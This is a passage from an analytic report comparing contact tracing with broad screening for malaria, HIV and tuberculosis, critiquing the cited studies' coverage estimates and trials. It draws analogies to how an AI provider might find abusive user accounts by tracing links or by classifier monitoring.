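Parker and colleagues used two years of records from village clinics, which linked every patient to a house. They called the houses with a malaria case in one month the index houses, then counted how many of the next month's cases occurred in those houses or within 50 metres, 100 metres, and so on. For comparison, they picked the same number of houses at random.

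Falciparum malaria, the deadliest kind, triggered 24 searches. In 13 of them, the village had no falciparum cases in the following month, so there were none to find in any house. In the other 11, searching the index houses alone found a median of 14% of the month's cases, while searching the same number of random houses found a median of 0%. Tracing was clearly better than random searching, but it missed most cases.

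Widening the circle to 100 metres raised the median to about 70%, and widening it to 150 metres raised it to 100%, but at that radius the teams would have visited about three-quarters of the houses in the village. Tracing's advantage ends at 200 metres according to the results section, but at 150 metres according to the abstract.

Houses were also an imperfect guide to where people caught malaria, because many villagers sleep in huts near their fields during the farming season. When Parker and colleagues added the huts to the map, a circle of 250 metres included a median of 71% of falciparum cases, a smaller share than a circle of 150 metres had included without the huts.

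The simulation counts only people who fell ill and went to a clinic, but programmes trace mainly to find infected people who feel well. Blood surveys in the same villages found that 71% of people with a positive rapid test for falciparum had no fever. If infections without fever cluster more tightly around patients than the clinic cases do, the simulation understates the value of tracing.

An earlier simulation from southern Zambia looks more favourable. *Efficiency of Household Reactive Case Detection for Malaria in Rural Southern Zambia* (Searle, Shields and colleagues, 2013) extended household survey results to about 8,000 households in each of two areas. Searching within 500 metres of every index household would have reached 76% of infected people in the area where 8% of people tested positive, and 90% in the area where 23% did.

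But those circles covered about half of all the households in each area, and the 76% includes the patients themselves and their infected housemates. Outside the patients' households, the search found 54% of infections by visiting about half of the households, as calculated from the paper's household counts. A random search of the same size would have found nearly as many, so here too widening the circle helped mainly by adding tests. The simulation also assumed that everyone inside the circle would be at home and agree to a test.

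### Infections lost before a search begins

Searle, Hamapumbu and colleagues (2016) estimated how many infections lead to a clinic diagnosis and a search in an area of southern Zambia where 2.9% of the 32,370 residents were infected (*Evaluation of the operational challenges in implementing reactive screen-and-treat*).

| Stage | People | Share of all infections |
|---|---|---|
| Infected | 937 | 100% |
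| Have a fever | 214 | 23% |
| Seek care at a clinic | 76 | 8% |
| Test positive there | 73 | 8% |
| Have not travelled recently, so qualify for a search | 69 | 7% |

More than three-quarters of infected people are missed at the first step because they have no fever, and nearly two-thirds of the rest are missed because they do not go to a clinic. The test and the travel rule together exclude only seven more people, so better tests at the clinic would start very few extra searches.

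If health workers followed up all 69 patients and tested everyone in their households, they would find another 76 infections. Together with the 73 people diagnosed at the clinic, that makes 149, or 16% of the total. Testing neighbours as well would raise the figure to 22%, close to the roughly 20% of abusers found in the previous section's worked example.

In the real programme, health workers followed up only 32% of eligible patients, mainly because they did not have enough tests, and about a third of residents in the households they reached missed the screening. At that level of follow-up, the estimated share of infections found falls to 9%, or 11% with neighbours included. Clinics alone would find about 8%, so tracing added about one percentage point, or three with neighbours.

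As cases rose during the rainy season, health workers followed up a smaller proportion of them. They also found it hard to judge the programme's 140-metre limit, and 28 of the 41 neighbouring households they screened were outside it. Screening those households found most of the infections, since only one of the 13 infected neighbours lived within 140 metres. Twelve of the 13 lived within 250 metres.

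Slow follow-up is common elsewhere. *Implementation and fidelity of reactive surveillance and response strategies for malaria elimination* (Oo, Tun and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies. Staff investigated 97% of cases on time in China, but only 57% in Greater Mekong countries and 56% in Africa. Siv and colleagues found that even within northeast Cambodia, teams in one province usually completed about 89% of searches on time, compared with about 45% in the other.

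In western Kenya, tracing would have found an even smaller share of infections. About 12,900 of the 100,000 people in the hospital's catchment area were infected at any one time. The hospital confirmed between 70 and 160 cases in most months, and testing each patient's household and neighbours found about three more infections. Following up every confirmed case would have found 200 to 500 infections a month, or 1.5% to 3.9% of the total. Aidoo and colleagues estimated that also following up patients from the four local health posts would rarely raise this share above 10%. Tracing roughly doubled the number of infections found per test in this area, but it would have missed more than nine in ten symptomless infections.

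A team can also miss infections even after reaching the right house. Mukaka, Peerawaranun and colleagues (2021), in *Clustering of malaria in households in the Greater Mekong Subregion*, used a very sensitive molecular test in 16 villages in Myanmar, Vietnam, Cambodia and Laos. They found 1,223 infections, 1,052 of them in people without symptoms. They calculated that if every positive rapid test had prompted rapid testing of that person's household, teams would have tested 534 housemates and found five infections, or one per 107 tests. They would have missed the other 1,047 symptomless infections.

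Mukaka and colleagues concluded that infections cluster in households, and that rapid tests miss most infections because the blood contains too few parasites. Their evidence for clustering is weaker than it looks. They counted any household with at least two infected people as a cluster, and 65% of households with an infection dense enough for a rapid test to detect met that definition. But 19% of residents were infected, so someone with three or four housemates would have a roughly even chance of living with another infected person even if infections were scattered at random.

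The finding that the rapid tests performed poorly is more robust, and account reviews can have the same problem. If reviewers miss abuse in linked accounts, the provider will record a low yield and might wrongly conclude that the links were false.

### Why one simulation reaches 75%

A simulation by Stresman and colleagues gave a much more hopeful estimate. Index households contained about 75% of all infections when fewer than 5% of people were infected, and about 30% when more than 15% were. In southern Zambia, only 2.9% of people were infected, yet searching index households there would have found only 16% of infections.

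Part of the gap arises because rapid tests can miss light infections. Stresman and colleagues assumed that health workers would treat everyone in an index household without testing them, so these infections would be treated too. Under the same policy, the Zambian estimate rises from 16% to 28%.

The rest of the gap seems to come from how many households count as index households. If people in index households have four times the risk of everyone else, they must make up about 43% of the population to account for 75% of the infections. Even at ten times the risk, they would need to make up about 23%. In southern Zambia, the 69 households that qualified for a search contained just over 1% of the population.

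The Zambian estimate did not assume weaker clustering. It put the infection rate among patients' housemates at about 55%, 19 times the average for the area. That may well be too high, because the housemates' results came from the 2014 programme and the average from surveys in earlier years. But a lower rate would reduce the coverage further, so an overestimate here cannot explain why the estimate falls so far short of 75%.

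Stresman and colleagues' simulation also gave similar coverage whether index households were found by waiting for patients at clinics, testing people with fevers, or testing everyone. In a real village, testing everyone would identify far more index households than waiting at the clinic, so the simulation seems to leave out the loss of cases before a search begins, which is the largest loss in the Zambian estimate. Its method is also hard to reconstruct. The paper describes an assumed infection rate of 20% in the comparison group and, at the lowest level of transmission, 3% in the index group, which would be the opposite of clustering.

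The coverage estimates become easier to compare when their assumptions are side by side:

| Estimate | Conditions | Share of infections reached |
|---|---|---|
| Stresman and colleagues, under 5% infected | Index households already known, everyone in them treated | about 75% |
| Southern Zambia | Searches start from clinic patients, everyone in the household treated | 28% |
| Southern Zambia | Same searches, but only people with a positive rapid test treated | 16% |
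| Southern Zambia | Same, at the level of follow-up that health workers achieved | 9% |
| Western Kenya | One month of searches from hospital patients, including neighbours but not counting the patients | 1.5–3.9% |

The 75% is best read as the share of infections that tracing might reach if a programme had already found nearly every affected household. The equivalent assumption for an AI provider is that monitoring has already flagged at least one account in almost every abusive group. Monitoring would then deserve part of the credit for the result.

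### Missing comparisons and borrowed assumptions

Many malaria programmes test only the people around patients, so they know the yield there but not whether it is higher than elsewhere. A fair comparison group can be hard to find. *High-Altitude Plasmodium falciparum and Plasmodium vivax Reservoirs in Ethiopia* planned to test households that were more than a kilometre from any patient and had been free of malaria for six months. There were hardly any, and political unrest made it unsafe to visit random homes, so the paper left its few control samples out of the analysis. An AI provider can avoid this problem because it can draw a random sample of accounts at any time.

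Simulations can fill some of these gaps, but their results depend on their assumptions. *Advancing malaria reactive case detection in a Zambia-like setting* (Chiziba, Chiwaula and colleagues, 2025) modelled a programme like Zambia's and found that halving the number of health workers or tests would raise annual malaria cases by about 22%. To allow for clustering, the model multiplies the detection rate by 1.5, a figure from earlier modelling. The model is useful for comparing ways to run a programme, but because it assumes clustering, it adds no evidence that infections cluster.

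Chiziba and colleagues also assumed that searches reach 22% of symptomless infections, citing the 2016 study by Searle and colleagues. If they took this figure from the coverage estimate, it is too high, because that estimate was a share of all infections, including those diagnosed at clinics, and assumed complete follow-up. Excluding the clinic patients lowers it to about 16%, and accounting for the follow-up that health workers achieved lowers it to about 3%.

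A trial that compares areas with and without searches for infected people is needed to show whether finding them reduces malaria. Surveys and simulations of who is infected cannot show this.

Coverage over time is also uncertain. The Kenyan estimate compares one month of searches with all the infections present at one moment. A programme that searched all year would reach more people, but new infections would appear during that time. Aidoo and colleagues note that to calculate a yearly figure, researchers would need to know how long infections last, how many people catch malaria over the year, and how its hotspots move. A provider would need similar information about abusers, who can open new accounts while reviewers trace the old ones.

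## HIV and tuberculosis programmes that ran both methods

Unlike most malaria programmes, some HIV and tuberculosis programmes have searched both around known cases and elsewhere in the same area. Their records show how many people each method found and its yield. None assigned people to the methods at random, so the methods also differed in the people reached, the payments made and the definition of a case.

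### Undiagnosed HIV in Odessa

People who inject drugs have good reasons to avoid officials, so they are a closer parallel to AI abusers than malaria patients are. *Risk network approaches to locating undiagnosed HIV cases in Odessa, Ukraine* (Smyrnov, Williams and colleagues, 2018) compared three ways of finding people with undiagnosed HIV in a city where the virus spread early among people who inject drugs.

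The first was a tracing project, which *Social network approaches to locating people recently infected with HIV in Odessa* (Williams, Korobchuk and colleagues, 2019) describes in more detail. It began with 42 people with HIV, referred by local health services and a charity. Staff asked them whom they had injected drugs or had sex with in the past six months, who else had been present, and where they went to do either. Staff then tested those people and, whatever the results, their contacts. When they found someone with a recent infection, they traced contacts two steps further.

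The second was a 2013 survey that used respondent-driven sampling. Researchers choose a few first participants and give each one coupons, usually three, to pass on to others in the same population. Anyone who brings in a coupon joins the survey, receives a small payment and gets more coupons to hand out, and the person who passed on the coupon is also paid. Researchers use the method to draw a representative sample from a population that nobody has a list of, and they let the chains of recruitment grow long so that the first participants have little influence on the result. The method follows links between people, but it need not start from a known case. Odessa's four first participants were HIV-negative or did not know their status, so the survey was closer to risk-group screening than to tracing.

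The third method was outreach, in which workers offered tests to injectors at community sites and from vans.

| Method | People tested | New diagnoses | Yield | Tests per diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing | 1,252 | 183 | 14.6% | 7 |
| Respondent-driven sampling | 400 | 20 | 5.0% | 20 |
| Outreach | 13,936 | 331 | 2.4% | 42 |

Tracing had six times the yield of outreach, but outreach tested 11 times as many people and found 1.8 times as many new cases. Tracing would have been hard to expand to the same size because Smyrnov and colleagues preferred to start from recently infected people and struggled to find enough of them. Coverage is unknown for all three methods because nobody counted the undiagnosed infections in Odessa. *HIV treatment cascade among people who inject drugs in Ukraine* estimates the number of injectors with undiagnosed HIV nationwide at about 33,000.

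The three projects did not count new diagnoses the same way. Outreach workers turned away anyone who said they already had HIV, while the tracing and survey projects tested such people but did not count them as new diagnoses. Removing known positives from all three raises tracing's yield to 16.5% and the survey's to 6.4%, so on this point the published figures slightly understate how well tracing did.

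The comparison with the survey is more doubtful. HIV was about equally common in both groups, at 26.3% of traced people and 27.0% of survey participants. But 56% of the infected people in the tracing project said they had not known they had HIV, compared with 19% in the survey. Both figures rely on what people told interviewers, and the projects worded their questions differently. Tracing may have reached people whom other testing had missed, or its interviewers may have recorded more old diagnoses as new.

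The recruits also differed, as only 44% of the traced people injected drugs, while everyone in the other two groups did. This does not explain tracing's higher yield, because the yield rises to 18.7% when only injectors are counted. Traced injectors were also more often homeless and unemployed than those in the survey, but Smyrnov and colleagues found a similar gap in yield after adjusting for these and other traits. They had too little information about outreach clients to make the same adjustment.

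Payments could also have affected who came. The tracing project initially paid the equivalent of about $6 for an interview and $2.50 for each named contact who came in. The survey paid about $4 and $2.50, and outreach paid nothing. Payment may attract people who would otherwise avoid a test, and Williams and colleagues report that it led some people to take part more than once. An AI provider does not need to pay anyone to find linked accounts, but it also has nobody to confirm which links are real.

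Smyrnov and colleagues estimated that each new diagnosis cost $250 by tracing, $387 in the survey, and $941 by early outreach or $653 by later outreach. The tracing and survey figures are not comparable, because Ukraine's currency lost about two-thirds of its value during the project, and the tracing figure uses the exchange rate at the end while the survey figure uses the 2013 rate. Williams and colleagues also give tracing's costs at the 2013 rate, which come to about $626 per new diagnosis. About a fifth of that paid for laboratory work to measure the virus and date infections, but even without it tracing would have cost more than the survey. Smyrnov and colleagues believed that the currency's fall had made them understate tracing's advantage, but these figures suggest they overstated it.

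### Shared places and recent infections

Staff recruited about 1,000 of the 1,252 people in Odessa's "risk networks" at places that participants had named. These recruits made up 85% of the networks of recently infected index cases and 72% of the other networks, so most people in the networks were not personal contacts of anyone in the project. Williams and colleagues think many of the recruits had seldom or never injected or had sex with the person who named the place.

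Neither paper gives separate yields for places and personal contacts. The Odessa result is therefore mainly evidence for searching places that known cases visit, rather than for following personal links. The nearest equivalent of such a place at an AI provider might be a proxy service that several banned users used.

Some index cases may also be better starting points than others. In Odessa, tracing from recently infected people found undiagnosed HIV in 16.3% of those tested, compared with 12.2% when tracing from people with older infections. There was good reason to expect this, since someone infected a few months ago may lead tracers to the person who infected them, or to others infected too recently to have been tested. But the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, 1.01 to 1.95, only just excludes no difference. Recent infections were about equally common in the two sets of networks,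 at 1.8% and 2.1%.

A newer study found no benefit. *Results of integrating recency testing into routine index testing services in Lusaka* (Pry, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) compared the contacts of 20 recently infected people in Zambia's capital with the contacts of 297 others. Eight of 28 contacts tested positive in the first group (28.6%) and 67 of 240 in the second (27.9%). With only 28 contacts in the first group, its true rate could be from about 11% to 46%, so the study can't rule out a difference as large as Odessa's.

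The date of diagnosis may matter more than the date of infection. *Profile of partners who completed HIV testing*, an evaluation of Ukraine's partner-tracing programme, found more new cases among the partners of people diagnosed within the past six months. The date of diagnosis is also the closer parallel for an AI provider, which knows when it caught an account but may not know when the abuse began.

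### Network testing in other places

Respondent-driven sampling can become a form of tracing if researchers give the first coupons to known cases. *Social network methods for HIV case-finding among people who inject drugs* (Kan, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2018) describes a programme in Tajikistan that did this, with 422 of its 445 first participants already known to have HIV. The recruitment chains could continue indefinitely in one version of the programme, while in the other staff stopped giving out coupons after two HIV-negative recruits in a row. The programme also sent current and former injectors, and people living with HIV, to offer tests directly.

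The unlimited chains found 32 cases among 2,143 people (1.5%), the restricted chains found 90 among 3,517 (2.6%), and outreach found 68 among 4,640 (1.5%). The restricted chains' higher yield is weak evidence for abandoning a chain after a few negative results, because the restricted version ran later and did more of its testing in the region with the highest yield. Once Kan and colleagues adjusted for location, age, sex and testing history, the two versions did not clearly differ, but both did better than outreach.

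Of the clients reached through outreach, 85% had never had an HIV test, compared with about 68% of those in the coupon chains. An AI provider might see the same pattern if tracing links led back to users it had already reviewed, while monitoring found users it had not.

The Tajik records also suggest that people's infection status was more closely linked to that of the person who recruited them than to that of the person who started the chain. Among people recruited directly by someone with HIV, 5.3% tested positive, twice the rate among people recruited by someone without it. Whole chains that started from a person with HIV had a yield of 2.6%, compared with 3.3% for chains that started from a person without it, but there were only 23 of the latter, so that difference could easily be due to chance.

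*Social network-based approaches to HIV testing* (Choong, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies that compared network testing with other approaches, mostly testing at particular venues. The share of people newly testing positive was 1.84 times as high with network testing (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 3.35). Choong and colleagues rated the certainty of this evidence as low. All 13 studies were non-randomised and their results varied widely, so the average is a weak prediction for a new setting.

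In the ten studies of men who have sex with men, network testing again found new cases in a higher share of people than the other approaches did, but fewer cases in total. It found 803 new cases among 22,871 people (3.5%), while the other approaches found 915 among 70,004 (1.3%).

Some programmes asked uninfected people at high risk to recruit their friends, so not all of the network testing was tracing from known cases. Choong and colleagues describe a study in Malawi that included both kinds of recruiter. Among contacts of HIV-positive recruiters from a clinic, 31% had HIV, compared with 11% among contacts of HIV-negative recruiters from the community. The recruiters differed in more than their infection status, but the gap suggests that starting from a known case has a benefit beyond the use of social ties.

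The cost table in Choong and colleagues' paper does not support the claim in their abstract that network testing is generally cheaper per diagnosis. In a Mexican study, each diagnosis cost $5,273 through networks and $3,828 at venues. In an American study, it cost $16,949 through networks and $3,823 at venues. Network testing was cheaper in a second American study, but only slightly cheaper than hospital testing, at $15,683 compared with $16,773. Tracing the partners of known patients cost $61,418 per diagnosis in that study, the most of any method in the table.

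### Partner tracing in Zambia

HIV programmes use the term "index testing" for tracing the sexual partners and children of someone with the virus. *Index and targeted community-based testing to optimize HIV case finding* (Mwango, Stafford and colleagues, 2020) describes the first year of a programme linked to 37 Zambian clinics. Its health workers traced partners and also offered tests at workplaces, markets, bus stations and other places chosen to reach people at risk, especially men.

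Of 11,762 contacts tested, 5,260 were positive (44.7%). The other community testing found 5,714 positives among 26,493 people (21.6%). Tracing needed about half as many tests per diagnosis but found 454 fewer people. These rates do not include the work of finding contacts. Patients named 20,130 contacts, and health workers never reached 4,469 of them.

The health workers excluded known positives from the tracing figures. They reached 15,661 contacts, of whom 3,899 already had a diagnosis, and tested only the rest. As a share of all contacts reached, tracing's yield was 33.6%. Mwango and colleagues do not report whether staff at the workplaces and markets also excluded known positives.

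The high yield at those sites suggests that staff may have counted some previously diagnosed people as new cases. In Zambia, 11.1% of adults have HIV, including those who already know it, yet 21.6% of the people tested at the sites were counted as new cases. The sites could have been well chosen, or some people already on treatment could have failed to say so.

Such retesting is common in the region. In *Have We Met Before?*, Steiner, Poirot and colleagues (2026) examined 1,925 people in Eswatini whose infections appeared to be both new and recent. Of these, 40.6% had so little virus that they were probably already on treatment. The share was 50.0% in community testing and 35.4% in clinic-based partner tracing. The 1,925 were a small and unusual subset of those who tested positive, but Steiner and colleagues also cite an estimate of 37% for apparently new diagnoses in Zambia.

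If retests were more common at the workplaces and markets than among traced partners, the true gap in yield was wider than the published gap. An excess of 454 retests, equal to 8% of the diagnoses made outside tracing, would also erase the lead in total cases that testing outside tracing had. A provider could make a similar mistake by counting a banned user who returns with a new account as a new abuser.

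Tracing in Zambia depended heavily on the other testing. The programme offered tracing to 12,391 people: 5,714 found by other community testing, 5,260 found by tracing, and 1,417 existing patients with high levels of virus. Tracing therefore found about 0.42 new cases for each person offered it. Because that is less than one, tracing without new cases from other testing would soon run out of people to start from. At the same rate, tracing from the 1,417 existing patients alone would have found about 1,050 people instead of 5,260.

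The difference in yield is usually smaller elsewhere. *Comparison of community-based HIV counselling and testing (CBCT) through index client tracing* reports that in South Africa, 10.3% of tests were positive in partner tracing, compared with 7.3% in other community testing. *Scaling Up Testing for Human Immunodeficiency Virus Infection Among Contacts* reports rates of 9.8% for partner tracing and 4.1% for all testing among people aged 15 and over across 20 countries.

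Tracing made up only 2.4% of the tests in those 20 countries, so at these rates it produced about 6% of the positive results. *Optimal HIV testing strategies for South Africa*, a modelling study, attributes a similar share of new diagnoses in 2010–2015 (7.4%) to testing the partners of newly diagnosed people, and 43.6% to general testing. *Sex Differences in HIV Testing* notes that routine testing of clinic visitors finds the most new cases in sub-Saharan Africa as a whole.

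### Tuberculosis screening in Ho Chi Minh City

Tuberculosis spreads through the air, so patients often cannot know who infected them or whom they have infected. In *Evaluating the yield of systematic screening for tuberculosis among three priority groups*, Vo, Codlin and colleagues (2020) studied a two-year search for tuberculosis in six districts of Ho Chi Minh City, Vietnam. Health workers questioned 321,020 people about symptoms and referred some for a chest X-ray and further tests.

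| Group | People questioned | Patients who started treatment | People questioned per patient | X-rays per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household contacts | 24,232 | 85 | 285 | about 111 |
| Other close contacts | 3,182 | 39 | 82 | about 26 |
| Residents of priority areas | 293,606 | 1,014 | 290 | about 33 |

Residents of priority areas made up 89% of the 1,138 patients. Close contacts had by far the highest yield per person questioned, but health workers could list only about one for every three patients. Vo and colleagues suspect that stigma discouraged patients from naming people. The two contact groups together accounted for 124 patients, equal to about 1% of the 14,365 people who started tuberculosis treatment in those districts over the two years.

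Household contacts appear to have been at no greater risk than residents of priority areas, but the screening rules make this comparison unreliable. Health workers referred every household contact for an X-ray, but referred people in the other groups only if they had symptoms or a history of tuberculosis, or asked for an X-ray. Only about 40% of household contacts had the X-ray, as many who felt well did not go. The search may have missed tuberculosis in some of the contacts who were not X-rayed.

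The comparison changes when diagnoses are counted per X-ray, as in the last column of the table. Residents of priority areas had more than three times as many diagnoses per X-ray as household contacts, and nearly as many as close contacts. The questions had ruled out most healthy residents before the X-rays, as a classifier rules out most innocent accounts. The figures are approximate because some patients received a diagnosis without an X-ray.

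The timing of the search may also have lowered the yield among household contacts. Health workers visited two-thirds of households within a month of the patient starting treatment, but infected relatives can take much longer to fall ill. Vo and colleagues cite an earlier Vietnamese trial in which the first visit found only about a quarter of the household cases eventually detected. Similarly, a provider that reviews a linked account once, before its owner has misused it, would find no misuse and might never review it again.

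Neighbours accounted for 35 of the 39 patients found among close contacts, or one for every 46 neighbours screened. The original tuberculosis patients had chosen which neighbours to name, and they may have picked those they had heard coughing. If so, part of the high yield came from their knowledge of who was ill, which a list of everyone living nearby would not contain.

Vo and colleagues conclude that most of the people they found had not been in contact with a known patient. Their definition of a priority area makes that hard to establish. It covered slums and boarding houses, but also any home within 50 metres of a known patient or in the same administrative neighbourhood. Some of the 1,014 patients were therefore found through what was in effect a ring search, and the paper does not give their number. The health workers also screened whoever was convenient to reach, usually during the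 day, when many people of working age were out. To avoid the first problem, a provider would need to record whether each abusive account was linked to an index case, including accounts found by monitoring.

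## Randomised trials

Randomised trials avoid the main weakness of the HIV and tuberculosis comparisons. They assign methods to groups at random, so the groups should otherwise be alike. Trials of case finding usually randomise whole districts or villages, because curing one person also lowers that person's neighbours' risk of infection.

### Tracing households in Vietnam

*Household-Contact Investigation for Detection of Tuberculosis in Vietnam* (Fox, Nhung and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial in 70 districts. In 36 of them, clinics invited people who lived with a tuberculosis patient to come for screening. In the other 34, clinics waited for those people to come forward. All the patients had smear-positive tuberculosis, which means the bacteria were visible in their sputum under a microscope.

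*Household contact investigation for tuberculosis in Vietnam* (Fox, Nhung and colleagues, 2013), the trial's protocol, describes a plan to screen each contact four times over two years. Each visit included questions about symptoms, a physical examination and a chest X-ray, and anyone with suspicious results gave sputum samples. Staff in the control districts told contacts about the symptoms of tuberculosis and advised them to visit a clinic if they developed any.

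Over the two years, the tuberculosis programme registered 180 cases among 10,069 contacts in the screening districts (1,788 per 100,000) and 110 among 15,638 contacts in the control districts (703 per 100,000). Repeated screening therefore found about two and a half times as many cases per contact as waiting did (relative risk 2.5, 95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.2). Everyone in the trial was a contact, so this result does not show whether contacts were at higher risk than other people.

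According to TB Online's *Proactive checks of household members improves on standard passive case finding*, clinics had to screen about 75 people for each extra registered case. Two-thirds of contacts came to the six-month visit and 56% to the 12-month visit. The yield was still 1.8%, about five times that among household contacts in the Ho Chi Minh City programme, probably partly because of the repeat visits.

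The relative risk was higher for smear-positive disease, the most infectious kind, at 6.4, but that figure may be too high. By TB Online's counts, 160 of the 180 cases in the screening districts were smear-positive, compared with 39 of the 110 in the control districts. Other forms of tuberculosis were therefore less than half as common among contacts in the screening districts as in the control districts. Staff in the screening districts may have tested more sputum and so confirmed cases that control districts registered without a positive smear.

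Tracing added few cases to the total. The 10,964 patients in the trial had an average of 2.3 enrolled contacts each. If screening found a case in 1.8% of those contacts, clinics would find one new case for every 24 index patients whose households they screened, or about 0.04 per patient. That is a tenth of the figure for HIV partner tracing in Zambia.

### Screening everyone in Ca Mau

*Community-wide screening for tuberculosis in a high-prevalence setting* (Marks, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial of the opposite approach in Ca Mau, a province in southern Vietnam. In 60 small areas, health workers screened residents aged 15 and over once a year for three years, regardless of symptoms. They used a rapid test that detects the bacteria's genetic material in sputum. In another 60 areas, detection relied on patients coming forward.

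In the fourth year, the researchers tested about 42,000 people in each group. They found tuberculosis in 53 people in the screened areas (126 per 100,000) and 94 in the control areas (226 per 100,000). The prevalence ratio was 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 0.78), so tuberculosis was 44% less common after three rounds of screening than after waiting for patients to come forward.

This took a lot of testing. The difference of 100 cases per 100,000 means that health workers had to screen about 1,000 people a year for three years to have one fewer person with tuberculosis in the fourth. (This leaves out the benefit to people whom the programme cured earlier.)

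The trial did not show that screening reduced the spread of infection to young children. Among children born in 2012, 3.3% had been infected in the screened areas and 2.6% in the control areas, a ratio of 1.29 with an interval from 0.70 to 2.36. These children were about two when screening began, so some may have been infected before screening could have any effect.

### Cases found and disease remaining

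The 2.5 from the household trial and the 0.56 from Ca Mau are not directly comparable because they measure different things. The household trial counted cases found among contacts, where a higher number was better, while the Ca Mau trial counted the disease left in the whole population, where a lower number was better. Each trial compared one kind of search with waiting, and neither compared the two searches with each other. The trials also used different tests and numbers of rounds.

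Tracing could find 2.5 times as many cases among contacts as waiting would and still barely change the total number of people with tuberculosis. Suppose a province has a million adults, and 2,260 of them have tuberculosis, the same rate as in Ca Mau's control areas. Another 10,000 people live with a known patient. If tracing has the same effect as in the household trial, it will find about 109 more cases among them than waiting would. Even if all 109 were ill at the same time, finding them would reduce the number of people with tuberculosis by only about 5%, plus any infections this prevented.

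The choice between tracing and monitoring should depend on how much harm remains under each. The number of cases found is a good substitute only if each find prevents about the same amount of harm. Some of the extra patients found in the household trial would probably have gone to a clinic a few months later, in which case screening prevented only those months of illness and spread. Similarly, banning an account a week earlier prevents a week of abuse, unless the user soon opens another account.

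### Both searches in one trial

ZAMSTAR, a trial in 24 communities in Zambia and South Africa's Western Cape, tested a household search and a community-wide search for tuberculosis and measured how much disease remained. *Effect of household and community interventions on the burden of tuberculosis* (Ayles, Muyoyeta and colleagues, 2013) describes the trial's factorial design. All the communities had improved clinic services, and each was randomly assigned to also have the household programme, the community programme, both or neither. The researchers could estimate each programme's effect by comparing all the communities that had it with all those that did not.

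Staff in the household programme asked people who lived with adult tuberculosis patients about symptoms and tested those who had any, according to *Intensified household contact tracing, prevention and treatment support*, the protocol of a later South African trial. The programme also offered HIV care. The community programme consisted of publicity, lessons in schools, faster sputum collection at clinics and mobile collection points, as *Community-based active case-finding interventions for tuberculosis* describes.

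The programmes ran for three years. In 2010, the researchers assessed 64,463 randomly chosen adults and found tuberculosis in 894. They also tested 8,809 schoolchildren for new infections over a median of four years. In the results below, a ratio under 1 favours the programme:

| Outcome | Household programme (95% interval) | Community programme (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Adults with tuberculosis | 0.82 (0.64–1.04) | 1.09 (0.86–1.40) |
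| New infections in schoolchildren | 0.45 (0.20–1.05) | 1.36 (0.59–3.14) |

Neither programme had a statistically significant effect. Ayles and colleagues see "some evidence" of a benefit from the household programme because the estimates for both outcomes favour it. Its results for adults are compatible with anything from a 36% reduction in tuberculosis to a 4% increase. The results for the community programme rule out a reduction of more than about 14%, so it almost certainly fell far short of the 44% reduction seen in Ca Mau.

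The paper's abstract does not compare the two programmes directly, but its figures allow a rough estimate. If the programmes acted independently, tuberculosis was about 25% less common with the household programme than with the community programme (ratio 0.75, 95% interval about 0.53 to 1.06). ZAMSTAR therefore weakly favours tracing, though the interval includes no difference. The trial also cannot separate the effect of tracing from that of the HIV care, which may have reduced tuberculosis by itself.

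ZAMSTAR's community programme was also a weak form of untargeted search. It relied on people to bring in sputum, which laboratories examined under a microscope. In Ca Mau, health workers set out to give every adult a genetic test. The two trials took place in very different epidemics, since HIV drives much of the tuberculosis in southern Africa, but the difference in method is large enough to matter. For an AI provider, the ZAMSTAR programme is closer to a button for reporting abuse than to a classifier that scans every conversation, and a poor result for the button would be little evidence of how well the classifier works.

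### Treating everyone near a malaria case

Four malaria trials compared two responses to a detected case. In some areas, health workers gave malaria drugs to everyone living near the patient without testing them. In the others, they used tests to decide whom to treat. Treating everyone also treats people with light infections that rapid tests miss, and the drugs protect healthy people for a few days or weeks.

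Teams that treat without testing do not confirm any cases, so a count of cases found would make their work look useless. The trials instead measured how much malaria or infection there was afterwards. A ratio below 1 favours treating everyone:

| Country | Outcome | Adjusted ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Namibia | Locally acquired malaria cases | 0.52 | 0.16–0.88 |
| Eswatini | All malaria cases | 0.93 | 0.54–1.62 |
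| The Gambia | Odds of infection at the end of the season | 0.71 | 0.27–1.84 |
| Zambia | Children with antibodies from recent infection | 0.62 | 0.39–0.97 |

The Namibian result, which looks the strongest, depends heavily on statistical adjustment. Hsiang, Ntuku and colleagues (2020) recorded 30.8 cases per 1,000 person-years where teams treated everyone within 500 metres and 38.3 where they tested first (*Effectiveness of reactive focal mass drug administration and reactive focal vector control*). The unadjusted ratio was 0.82, with an interval from 0.26 to 1.37.

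Adjusting the result was reasonable because the areas where teams treated everyone had had more malaria the year before. But Hsiang and colleagues also adjusted for how quickly and completely teams responded, and adjusting for factors that can be known only after a trial has begun can introduce bias. *Reactive Case Detection and Treatment and Reactive Drug Administration* (Steinhardt, KC and colleagues, 2023), a review of these trials, reports a ratio of 0.71 (interval 0.22 to 1.20) with adjustment for the previous year's malaria alone.

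In Eswatini, teams from the national malaria programme responded to only about two-thirds of index cases because of shortages of staff and fuel, bad weather and empty houses, according to *Effectiveness and safety of reactive focal mass drug administration (rfMDA) using dihydroartemisinin–piperaquine* (Vilakati, Mngadi and colleagues, 2021). More than a third of index patients had recently travelled abroad, and treating their neighbours could not prevent infections caught elsewhere. The trial also compared testing people within 500 metres with treating people generally within only 200 metres.

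The Gambian trial treated almost everyone it aimed to treat, but many villages had no detected patient to prompt treatment. *Reactive, self-administered malaria treatment against asymptomatic malaria infection* (Okebe, Dabira and colleagues, 2021) describes the trial, which randomised 50 villages. When someone in a treatment village fell ill with malaria, health workers gave drugs to everyone in the patient's compound, a group of houses shared by an extended family. In control villages, nurses took blood for later testing and gave rapid tests only to people with symptoms. In 2018, 979 of 1,014 residents of the affected compounds took the drugs. But 14 of the 25 treatment villages reported no malaria patients that year, so nobody there received the drugs, even though some villages without patients had infected residents.

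Okebe and colleagues also analysed only the villages with at least one patient, across both years of the trial. In those villages, the odds of infection were about half as high where everyone was treated (odds ratio 0.51, interval 0.30 to 0.86). This analysis was unplanned, so it is weaker evidence than the main result, but it suggests that treatment may work well where it is given and still have little effect overall.

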